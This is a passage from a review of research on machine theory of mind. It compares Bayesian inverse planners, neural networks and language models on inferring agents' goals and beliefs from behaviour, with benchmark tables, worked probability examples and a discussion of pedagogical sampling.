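The planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues starts with one prior over how strongly each agent favors each object and another over the agent's rationality parameter, β, and updates both from one video to the next. If every strength of preference between two objects is equally likely at first, then after eight visits to the blue object the probability of a ninth is 0.9, just as for a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads eight times. For a new agent, the probability is 0.5 again. The planner can also learn that an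 agent is erratic and stop predicting short routes for it. If a wall surrounds an object, the planner removes that object from the possible goals and rescales the other probabilities.

These assumptions are clearly enough for the benchmark, but the researchers also gave the planner the positions of all the objects and the rules for keys and barriers. They also tuned its last step, which converts surprise into a judgment of plausibility, on synthetic episodes. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) cite this tuning and the strong assumptions as reasons not to compare the planner's scores with their own network's. The planner's success doesn't show how a learner could acquire such assumptions from data.

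### Later networks

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2022) tried a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Bortoletto's group built IRENE, which combines a transformer with a network that represents the objects in a scene and their spatial relations. The table compares both models with the best of the three early networks on each task.

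| What the observer should expect | Best early network | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its preferred object | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| The agent settles for an object it can reach | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient agents take efficient routes | 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 |
| The agent fetches a key only if it needs one | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 |

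The video transformer usually predicted that the agent would go to its preferred object, but it did not distinguish that agent from a newcomer. It may have learned which object gets visited without learning what a particular agent wants. Hein and Diepold found in their error analysis that the model tended to exploit particular features of the videos.

IRENE's results are harder to interpret. It seems to link a preference to the agent that showed it, yet it performs at chance when the preferred object moves. A version that received only the relations between adjacent things scored 98.2% on the two-agent task but only 31.7% on one of the efficient-route tests. A network that predicts routes so badly probably isn't solving the two-agent task by inferring what each agent wants, so some other difference between the videos may explain its high score.

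Bortoletto and colleagues also retrained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks. Training on the preference task alone, or on the multiple-agent task alone, left it near chance on the test with two agents, while training on both raised it above chance. Adding the barrier task to those two brought the score back to about chance, and it recovered only when the fourth task was also included. The network may therefore not simply be combining lessons from each task.

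Leaving the barrier task out of training while keeping the other three raised IRENE's average on the key tests from 71.5% to 80.4%. The score rose because a network that has never seen a removable barrier predicts that agents go straight to the object, which is correct in two of the three versions of the test.

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that introduced more tasks with agents and objects and a self-supervised network. The study again found that neural networks were limited at attributing goals. These are specialized networks that learn from short animations, so their scores are a poor guide to what larger models can do.

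### Shortcuts

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a second benchmark, tests more directly whether an observer depends on shortcuts. Its three-dimensional animations show a ball, cone or cube jumping over walls, climbing ramps and crossing gaps. Its four scenarios concern preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles and the effort an agent will make for a goal. Each scenario has several versions, so that a cue that works in one fails in another.

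One study compared ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet, with an inverse planner that had a built-in physics simulator. It trained both models on every version of each scenario, then tested how well they did when one version or one whole scenario was left out of training. Individual people averaged 91%.

| Observer | Trained on everything | Tested on a new version | Tested on a new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
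| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| Inverse planner | 96% | 94% | 94% |

ToMnet-G's score of 90% is similar to human performance, but its accuracy varied widely between conditions. In the preference scenario, the network scored 100% when a harder obstacle stood in front of the less-liked object, and 57% or 67% when both objects took equal effort to reach. It could have achieved the perfect scores by predicting that agents avoid obstacles, without using the preferences this agent had shown.

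The new versions exposed other shortcuts. In one surprising ending, the agent passes through a wall. When ToMnet-G had not trained on that version, it scored 5%, meaning it nearly always rated the impossible route as less surprising than the efficient one. This failure reflects how the model handles walls rather than how it attributes goals. The inverse planner started with the assumptions that walls are solid and that agents' goals are objects, whereas ToMnet-G had to learn everything from 1,920 training trials. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that training from scratch on their data alone is not enough.

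Aru, Labash and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mind the gap* that many of deep learning's apparent successes at theory of mind come from shortcuts, which they attribute to narrow tasks. When only a few things vary, some cue is likely to correlate with the right answer, and training rewards a network as much for using that cue as for reasoning about minds. They recommend complex, open-ended environments and more study of what networks represent internally.

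Open-ended environments should make more shortcuts fail, but they also make it harder for researchers to know which cues still work. Examining the network's internals could help, if researchers can recognize how it represents a goal.

### Memorizing tasks or learning a rule

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies how varied the training tasks must be before a network stops memorizing them. A transformer receives a series of points and predicts the next value. Each task has its own hidden weights **w**, which determine the values through *y* = **w** · **x** plus noise. The experiments vary how many different sets of weights appear in training.

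A network could solve this problem in two ways. It could memorize the training weights and average them according to how well each explains the points seen so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorized}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could use ridge regression, a general rule that works for weights it has never seen:

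$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where *X* and *y* collect the points and their values. This rule is the best one if the weights come from a bell curve centered on zero with a variance of one.

Suppose that every training task is a line through the origin with a slope of 1 or −1, and that σ² is 0.25. The network then receives the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. A memorizing network allows only the two training slopes, so it assigns almost all the probability to a slope of 1 and predicts a value of 3 at *x* = 3. The general rule estimates a slope of 0.48 and predicts 1.43, close to the correct 1.5. But the memorizing network would do better on the training tasks, because it would quickly identify the exact slope.

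With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and failed on new tasks. Above very roughly 16,000 tasks in the main experiments, it behaved like the second and could solve new tasks. The theory of Ortega and colleagues predicts that a network with enough capacity and training will match its training distribution exactly, which here would mean memorizing even a very long list of weights. The transformer therefore generalized because it did not match that distribution exactly.

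Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. They model a network as if it were weighing the two strategies by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favors simpler ones. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorize})}{P(\text{generalize})} = n\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where *n* is the effective amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and Δ*K* is how much more complex it is. The network should generalize at first and switch to memorizing when *n* exceeds Δ*K*/Δ*L*. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, making memorizing ten times as complex and halving its advantage in accuracy, the switch takes 20 times as much training. Wurgaft's group found that the time before the switch did grow faster than the number of tasks, and their model closely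 predicted transformers' outputs in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns.

### From regression to agents

Neither study involved agents, so any lesson for goal attribution is an inference. The closest equivalent to memorizing weights would be storing what each agent does in each situation. The general rule might be that agents take efficient routes to whatever they want. An observer that learned this rule could store one goal per agent and use the same model of planning for all of them.

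Suppose it takes 10 bits to store either a goal or what one agent does in one layout of a maze, and 200 bits to store a planner. For *A* agents seen in *L* layouts each, the two descriptions have these lengths:

$$\text{habits: } 10AL \qquad\qquad \text{goals: } 10A + 200$$

Describing the agents by their goals is shorter if *L*, the number of layouts in which each agent appears, is greater than 1 + 20/*A*, where *A* is the number of agents. A single agent would have to appear in at least 22 layouts. With 100 agents, two layouts each would be enough, because the planner is described only once for all of them. If each agent appears in only one layout, goals are never the shorter description, however many agents there are. On this reasoning, having many agents makes a model of planning worthwhile only if each agent is also seen in different circumstances.

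The number of training episodes can be misleading. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark has 10,000 training episodes about preferences, but in all of them the objects are right beside the agent. The objects' locations vary a lot, but the distance the agent must travel hardly varies, so a network can do well in training with a rule that works only at short distances. In ToMnet's original training, by contrast, the walls and objects changed from one episode to the next.

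A network needs enough capacity to represent a planner, but extra capacity also makes it easier to store habits. If the tradeoff Wurgaft's group describes applies to agents, making a network larger without making its data more varied could lead it to memorize more. Architecture also matters. When Bortoletto's group replaced IRENE's transformer with an older type of sequential network, the model's score on the two-agent test fell to chance, while most of its other scores hardly changed.

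### Labels for beliefs and desires

Researchers can train a network to represent goals instead of hoping that goals will emerge from prediction. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The pedestrian picks a category, then a destination in it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

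The observer, called BDIBottleneck, estimates a walker's desires from ten past walks. It estimates beliefs from those walks and five recent ones, because someone who stops visiting a favorite café may think it has closed. Its final part predicts the current destination from the walk so far and these two estimates, which are its only source of information about the walker's history.

During training, the observer received the walkers' true preferences, beliefs and destinations as labels. It learned from 2,040 walks by 15 walkers with eight patterns of belief. The table shows how often each observer identified the right destination when the same walkers had two new patterns of belief.

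| Observer | After half the walk | After the whole walk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of past visits | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network without labels for beliefs and desires | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| Network with labels but no bottleneck | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| BDIBottleneck | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Inverse planner | 34.0% | 94.4% |

The labels alone helped only a little, and forcing the prediction to go through the estimates of beliefs and desires helped more. The inverse planner combines counts of past visits with a model of how people walk to a destination. The researchers treat it as roughly the best possible observer because its model closely matches the simulation. But its accuracy is not a strict upper limit, since it estimates preferences from a few past walks and does not account for beliefs. With familiar patterns of belief, BDIBottleneck was slightly more accurate than the planner halfway through the walk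 (36.3% versus 34.8%).

By the end of the walk, the planner was far more accurate than BDIBottleneck, which identified the destination only about half the time even though the path ended there. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps and gets no signal that the walk has ended. The gap therefore reflects how the network processes a path more than how well it infers goals.

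Because the observer's estimates of beliefs and desires are explicit, researchers can edit them and see how the prediction changes. They replaced the estimate of a walker's desires halfway through a walk with one typical of another category of destination. This raised the predicted probability of that category by about 0.15 on average, or 0.34 when the new estimate included only destinations in that category.

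Editing the observer's estimate of a walker's beliefs had much less effect. Changing it so that the walker believed the true destination was closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because walkers in the simulation never head for a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief estimate also changed the observer's accuracy by less than one percentage point on the ordinary tests. Walkers believed that at most five of the 24 destinations were closed, so the observer could predict most walks without using beliefs. The observer became better at detecting false beliefs in a version of the simulation that had more of them.

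A stricter test compared the edited observer with the simulation. After each edit, the simulator reran the walker's choice of destination with the same new belief or desire. The observer ranked the resulting destination first in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the walkers involved, and in its top five in 33% to 47% of cases. Five destinations picked at random would include it 21% of the time.

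Real people's mental states aren't labeled, so Doering's group suggests looking for substitutes for the labels. The places a person often visits could stand in for desires. Substitutes for beliefs are harder to find, but if someone changes their route only after a transit agency announces a disruption, the timing is evidence of what they believed before and after the announcement.

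## How language models infer goals from behavior

ToMnet and its successors learned from recordings of agents, whereas language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of text. People wrote that text for their own purposes, and much of it is about other people pursuing theirs. A reader who has worked out what the suspects in a detective story want can predict the text more easily. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that a network that predicted such text as well as possible would take goals into account wherever they affect the next word.

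But text also offers an easier way to learn about goals. Writers often state what a character wants, and the same actions go with the same goals across many stories. A model could learn that people who open the fridge are usually hungry without being able to work out what a hungry person would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Only unusual situations can show whether a model has just learned such associations or can also reason from goals to actions.

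### False-belief stories

Researchers first gave language models versions of the Sally-Anne test. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that recent models passed many of them, and Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, caused a version of GPT-3 to fail.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests models on stories based on Ullman's changes, newly written so that they could not have been in the training data. It also tests whether reasoning step by step before answering helps a model. On ten of the 14 questions, Anthropic's Claude scored 100% with this reasoning and 70% without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it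 corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They conclude that training models to reason helps them find the right answer more reliably but probably doesn't give them a new ability.

All the models did badly on the other four questions. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would see right away that the flower was gone. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. The models may also be giving the standard answer to a famous test because the story resembles it so closely. Four questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

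These stories are a poor test of goal attribution, because the reader usually knows from the start what the character wants. Many researchers in the field are dissatisfied with such tests. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests, and hackathon participants worked on problems that go beyond Sally and Anne.

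### Recognizing a goal from actions

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested goal inference directly. A model received the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions in order, and had to give each goal a probability. In one world the agent stacks lettered blocks, with about 20 possible goals per problem. The other worlds involve a campus, a delivery service and robots at a dock.

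The researchers compared four models with an algorithm based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. If a goal has four landmarks and the agent has performed three, the goal scores 0.75. The algorithm chooses the goal with the highest score. The table shows how often the true goal was among an observer's top choices. Observers could name several goals as tied for first, so the table also shows precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named.

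| Observer | True goal included, 10% of actions seen | True goal included, all actions seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark algorithm | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on its knowledge of which goals are typical and does not use new evidence. This is slightly too strong, because as GPT-4o saw more actions, it named fewer goals (an average of 1.8, down from 4.1) and was right just as often, so its precision doubled. In the dock world, however, its precision was 13% even with every action visible, about what it would get by picking one of the seven or so goals at random.

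GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, probably because it did more computation before answering. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,200, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in advance, about 900. The required format also put the probabilities before the explanation, so GPT-5.4 can have done very little reasoning before giving them. The ranking therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS has learned more about agents. Long reasoning was also not enough on its own, since Qwen produced the most tokens and often returned no answer.

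GPT-OSS usually worked out what state the observed actions would lead to, then scored each goal by how much of it was already true. When the whole plan is visible, this gives the right answer without any reasoning about purposes, because the final state already satisfies the goal. When actions are missing, the same method can treat an intermediate state as the goal. With half the actions visible, GPT-OSS had a precision of 54%, compared with 64% for the landmark algorithm. The prompt did not mention that actions might be missing, which put the models at some disadvantage. Qwen sometimes labeled the sequence impossible and stopped.

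### Asking about one goal at a time

Inverse planning involves predicting what an agent would probably do if it had each possible goal. A language model may be able to make these predictions when prompted, even if it doesn't make them on its own. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a program that prompts a model for them.

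The first task resembles the food-truck experiments of Baker and colleagues. An agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant until it can see whether a Japanese one is open, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. GPT-4o first generated 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each of which received a prior probability of 5%. At every step, the program prompted GPT-4o to estimate how likely each available move would be under each hypothesis, then updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

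The hybrid assigned a final probability of 48.4% to the hypothesis that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the hypotheses directly, it assigned this one 1.2%, down from an initial 5%. A single prompt to reason step by step raised that to 11.9%. With two more elaborate prompting methods, GPT-4o assigned increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which the agent ended up eating. In another version, where the agent turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, the hybrid lowered the probability of the Japanese-first hypothesis to 0.3%.

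The same model supplied all the likelihoods in the hybrid, so it already had the relevant knowledge about how hungry people behave. But it did not use that knowledge to compare the alternatives when it answered directly.

Several smaller models also did worse when they, rather than the program, did the final calculation. Gelpí and colleagues tested this in a further study with ten paths and seven language models, and found that it made no difference for GPT-4o. Across the ten paths, the full hybrid with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with an ideal Bayesian observer. No model that answered directly correlated significantly with the observer, with or without a general instruction to think step by step.

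*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot that helps a person build something. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible design, then judges in a second call how well those predictions match what the person did. Because the language model makes the comparison itself, the method probably needs a fairly strong one.

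Comparing alternatives also helps an observer recognize when a choice reveals nothing about a person's preferences. In another of Gelpí's scenarios, Carol is planning a birthday dinner for Alice and has seen her choose food four times. Three of those times, Alice ate something plain because she was ill or had little choice. GPT-4o alone assigned a 62% probability to hypotheses that Alice likes plain or comforting food, and 5% to her actual tastes, Thai and Indian. The hybrid assigned 37% to her actual tastes. Like the children who saw Squirrel take discs from a box containing only discs, the hybrid inferred little from choices that Alice would have made regardless of her tastes.

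### Letting the language model choose the variables

Gelpí's group decided in advance what kind of mental states to look for. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave this to the language model, so that one program can handle questions about goals, beliefs, or one person's beliefs about another's. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the story and lists the states of the world, the actions and anything people say, in order.
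2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question, such as a goal or a belief, using only the last moment in the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and discards unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as that of an action given a belief and a goal. Bayesian inference then combines these into an answer.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or an earlier moment and tries again.

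To decide when to stop, AutoToM computes the utility of the current agent model *M*:

$$U(M) = -H(\text{answer}) - \alpha\,|M|$$

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. |*M*| is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for each.

In one story, Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. To infer whether she believes the roses are fresh, AutoToM first includes only their condition, what she observes and what she believes. These variables leave it unclear whether she noticed the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5. The entropy of 0.693 and a penalty of 0.04 for two hidden variables give a utility of −0.733. This is below the required −0.693, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would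 be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

The table compares AutoToM with GPT-4o, which AutoToM uses for all its language-model steps, and with SimToM, a prompting method in which GPT-4o first works out what a character knows.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | SimToM | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (stories like Sally-Anne) | 77.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% |
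| BigToM (everyday stories) | 82.4% | 77.5% | 86.9% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 63.6% | 47.6% | 81.4% |
| MMToM-QA (a person searching an apartment) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 75.5% |

On beliefs about beliefs, the simple prompt helped GPT-4o nearly as much as AutoToM did, so the model's main difficulty there seems to have been keeping track of who knew what. The prompt helped much less with the apartment searches, where AutoToM gained 31.5 percentage points. Those searches require interpreting a long series of actions, and filtering the facts by what someone knows does not explain why they opened one cabinet before another.

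AutoToM's performance also depended on which moments it included. It did much worse with only the last moment. Including every moment took more computation and reduced accuracy, probably because irrelevant events affected the estimates.

AutoToM's main weakness is that its stopping rule can accept a wrong answer if the program assigns that answer a high enough probability. With three hidden variables and the same complexity penalty per variable, the threshold is about 67%. If the language model misestimates how likely an action is, the program may therefore stop early with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues report that such errors occur when several possible values of a variable are similar, and that the program sometimes fails to add a variable it needs.

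### Long sequences of actions

Each video in MMToM-QA, the benchmark with the apartment searches, shows a simulated person performing about 36 actions. Half of the benchmark's 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals, and each question has two possible answers. The table shows scores on the goal questions for people and models given only a written description.

| Observer | All goal questions | Person's belief is true | Belief is false | Belief has just been updated | Later actions also shown |
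|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.0% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 42.7% |
| o3-mini | 46.8% | 64.0% | 38.6% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4% | 68.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4 with Gelpí's method | 67.5% | 78.4% | 46.6% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | 72.9% | 68.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 71.8% |

GPT-4 scored 2.7% on questions where a person had just updated a belief. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 must have followed some rule that reliably gave the wrong answer. These questions account for more than half of the gain from Gelpí's method. On questions about false beliefs, that method still did no better than guessing.

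OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer, mostly avoided GPT-4's systematic mistake, but their accuracy across all the goal questions was still close to chance. A later version of *AutoToM* (Zhang et al., 2025) also reports that its method did better than large reasoning models on five benchmarks. So reasoning had not closed the gap in 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores are weak evidence of how they would do.

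The scalable Bayesian planner in the last row comes from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). It queries a language model about one action at a time and combines the evidence. A single action may reveal almost nothing, but if each of 36 actions is 1.1 times as probable under one goal as under another, together they favor that goal by 1.1³⁶, or about 31 to 1. A model that judges the whole sequence at once can easily miss such a pattern. But small errors also accumulate, so if the language model is slightly biased toward the wrong goal at each step, the planner will end up giving high probability to the wrong goal.

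Zhang and Ouyang's group therefore improved the estimates for single actions. They trained a small language model on 1,000 simulated videos with labeled goals and beliefs, then used it to correct a large one that they did not train:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}$$

Suppose a person is looking for wine, and the large model gives a probability of 0.4 that they will go to the cabinet and 0.6 that they will go to the fridge. If training raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.3 to 0.6, its probability for the fridge fell from 0.7 to 0.4. The formula therefore doubles the large model's 0.4 for the cabinet and multiplies its 0.6 for the fridge by 0.4/0.7. After rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1, the cabinet has a probability of 0.70.

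The next table separates the effects of size and training when the planner used both video and text.

| Language model inside the planner | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained on the task | 83.7% | 51.3% |
| 405 billion parameters, untrained on the task | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained on the videos | 84.7% | 69.0% |
| 405 billion parameters, corrected by the trained small model | 87.1% | 77.1% |

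All four models combined the evidence with the same Bayesian method, but to infer goals they also needed good estimates of what a person with each goal would do next. A little relevant training improved these estimates more than a fiftyfold increase in model size did. Training barely changed the small model's score on beliefs, perhaps because a person's belief about where something is depends mostly on where they have looked.

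The training videos came from the same simulator as the test, so the small model may have learned how simulated people search. Real people may search differently. But the planner did almost as well in five settings it had not trained on, including a medieval castle and outer space, where it answered 75% to 76% of goal questions correctly.

Another solution is to leave planning to a conventional planner and use the language model only for language. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to a version of the doors, keys and gems puzzle in which keys may be hidden in boxes. Some participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, for example that the blue key must be in box 3, and others rated how likely the sentences were.

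A small language model translates each sentence into a formal statement about probabilities. For instance, "must" means that the player considers something at least 95% likely, and "might" means at least 20%. An inverse planner infers the player's goal and beliefs from the moves and calculates how probable the statement is. If the player passes the other boxes and opens box 3, the sentence about the blue key becomes much more plausible. The system's ratings correlated highly with people's, while GPT-4o's and Gemini Pro's did not explain people's judgments well. The system had some advantage because its probability thresholds were fitted to human ratings.

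### Beliefs and goals inside the network

A language model's answers can't show whether it represents an agent's beliefs and goals or produces the same answers some other way. Researchers have looked for such representations in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* that linear classifiers could predict from a model's activations whether a character believed a statement and, separately, whether the statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activations along the directions found by these classifiers, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed sharply.

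The second step was necessary because a variable that can be decoded need not be one that the model uses. A story that mentions Sally's marble leaves traces of that fact in the activations, whether or not they affect the prediction of where she will look. Suppose that the model's preference for one answer over another is **w** · **h**, where **h** is the list of activations, and that a classifier can read what Sally wants along some direction **v**. Moving the activations a distance *c* along **v** changes the preference by

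$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+c\,\mathbf{v}) - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = c\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

If **w** and **v** are at right angles, this is zero, even if the classifier is never wrong. The same problem arises in real networks, though they are more complicated. Conversely, a large enough shift may disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the variable. An intervention is more convincing when it changes the answer in a specific way the researchers predicted.

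Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interventions of this kind in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, and may or may not see what the other does. As it reads, the model gives each character, object and state a kind of index number and stores matching numbers together. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model uses their numbers to find the right state, then looks back to retrieve the word for it. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further number lets the model update the first character's beliefs with what the second one did.

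This mechanism tracks who knows what, but the stories state what everyone did and saw, so the model doesn't have to infer anyone's goal from their actions.

Comparable work on goals has started with the choices a language model makes as an agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much a model values each state it could move to. The value is a weighted sum of the activations associated with that state, and the researchers choose the weights so that a softmax agent with those values would make the same moves as the model. They do this separately for activations from before and after the model writes out its reasoning.

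The method is inverse reinforcement learning with activations as input, so the values it infers depend, as usual, on the assumed planner. It also finds whatever in the activations best predicts the moves, which may not be what produced them. Finally, the values that guide a model's own moves are different from the goals it attributes to someone else.

Researchers could use the corridor with goals A and B at its two ends to test whether a language model represents an agent's goal. They would give the model a story about an agent walking left toward A, then replace the activations that seem to encode "wants A" with those from a story about an agent that wants B. The model should now predict a step to the right. If the goals then swapped ends, it should predict a step to the left. If it still predicted a step to the right, it would have encoded the agent's direction rather than its goal.

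## When does a learner need to model a task designer and not only a distribution of tasks?

The observers described so far watch an agent walk through a maze, search an apartment or choose a restaurant. A learner in training can also observe someone's choices if a person picked its examples, tasks and rewards. It can treat these as draws from a task distribution, or as the choices of a task designer, an agent with a purpose. Both views often fit the same tasks, so the learner has to work out when modeling a designer adds anything to modeling the distribution.

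### Random and purposeful samples

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) show how the meaning of an example depends on how someone picked it. Suppose a room contains 20 objects, including five animals, two of which are cats. A speaker applies an unfamiliar word to one of the cats, and the word might mean "cat" or "animal".

In weak sampling, the speaker picks any object at random and then says whether the word applies to it. The chance of picking this cat is 1/20 whatever the word means, so the example favors neither meaning. In strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the things the word applies to. The chance of picking this cat is then 1/2 if the word means "cat" and 1/5 if it means "animal", which favors "cat" by 2.5 to 1. If the speaker picks a cat three times in a row, the odds are about 16 to 1.

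In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested whether 15-month-olds take into account how a sample was chosen. An experimenter took blue balls out of a box of blue and yellow ones and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which made no sound, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

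Suppose a share *b* of the balls in the box are blue, and the experimenter takes out *n* balls, all blue. If every ball squeaks, the probability of this is *bⁿ*, even if she is picking out squeaky balls. If only the blue ones squeak, it is 1 when she picks out squeaky balls and *bⁿ* when she draws blindly. An observer who initially gives a probability *s* to her picking out squeaky balls should therefore compare the two possibilities like this:

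$$L = \frac{P(\text{draws} \mid \text{all squeak})}{P(\text{draws} \mid \text{only blue squeak})} = \frac{b^n}{s + (1-s)\,b^n}$$

The lower *L* is, the less reason the infants have to expect the yellow ball to squeak. In the table, *s* is 0.5 except in the last row, where it is 0 because the infants could see that the draw was random.

| What the infants saw | Share of blue balls in the box | *L* | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
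|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls taken out by hand | 75% | 0.59 | 80% |
| One blue ball taken out by hand | 25% | 0.40 | 82% |
| Two blue balls taken out by hand | 25% | 0.12 | 47% |
| Three blue balls taken out by hand | 25% | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Three blue balls shaken out of the box | 25% | 1.00 | 76% |

When an experimenter drew three blue balls from a mostly yellow box, infants took this as a sign that the experimenter was choosing blue ones, much as older children did with Squirrel's rare discs. When the same three balls instead fell out of an upturned box, most infants expected the yellow ball to squeak too. The number of squeaks they heard does not explain the difference, because infants who saw one blue ball squeezed six times were as willing to try the yellow one as those who saw it squeezed fewer times.

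Each group had only about 15 infants, and a model in which infants always assume that people choose selectively fits the results nearly as well. In *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, Davis and Marcus (2014) also object to the choice of hypotheses. They count more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models of the experiment, which makes a good fit by one of them less impressive. But the contrast between choosing and shaking does not depend on the exact model.

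The infants may have thought the experimenter was showing them which balls squeak, or just that she liked squeaky balls. Gweon and colleagues point out that both ideas lead to much the same predictions in this experiment.

### How a teacher chooses examples

A teacher chooses examples for their effect on the learner. In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher favors examples *d* that would raise the learner's belief in the true hypothesis *h*, and the learner interprets each example on the assumption that the teacher does this:

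$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

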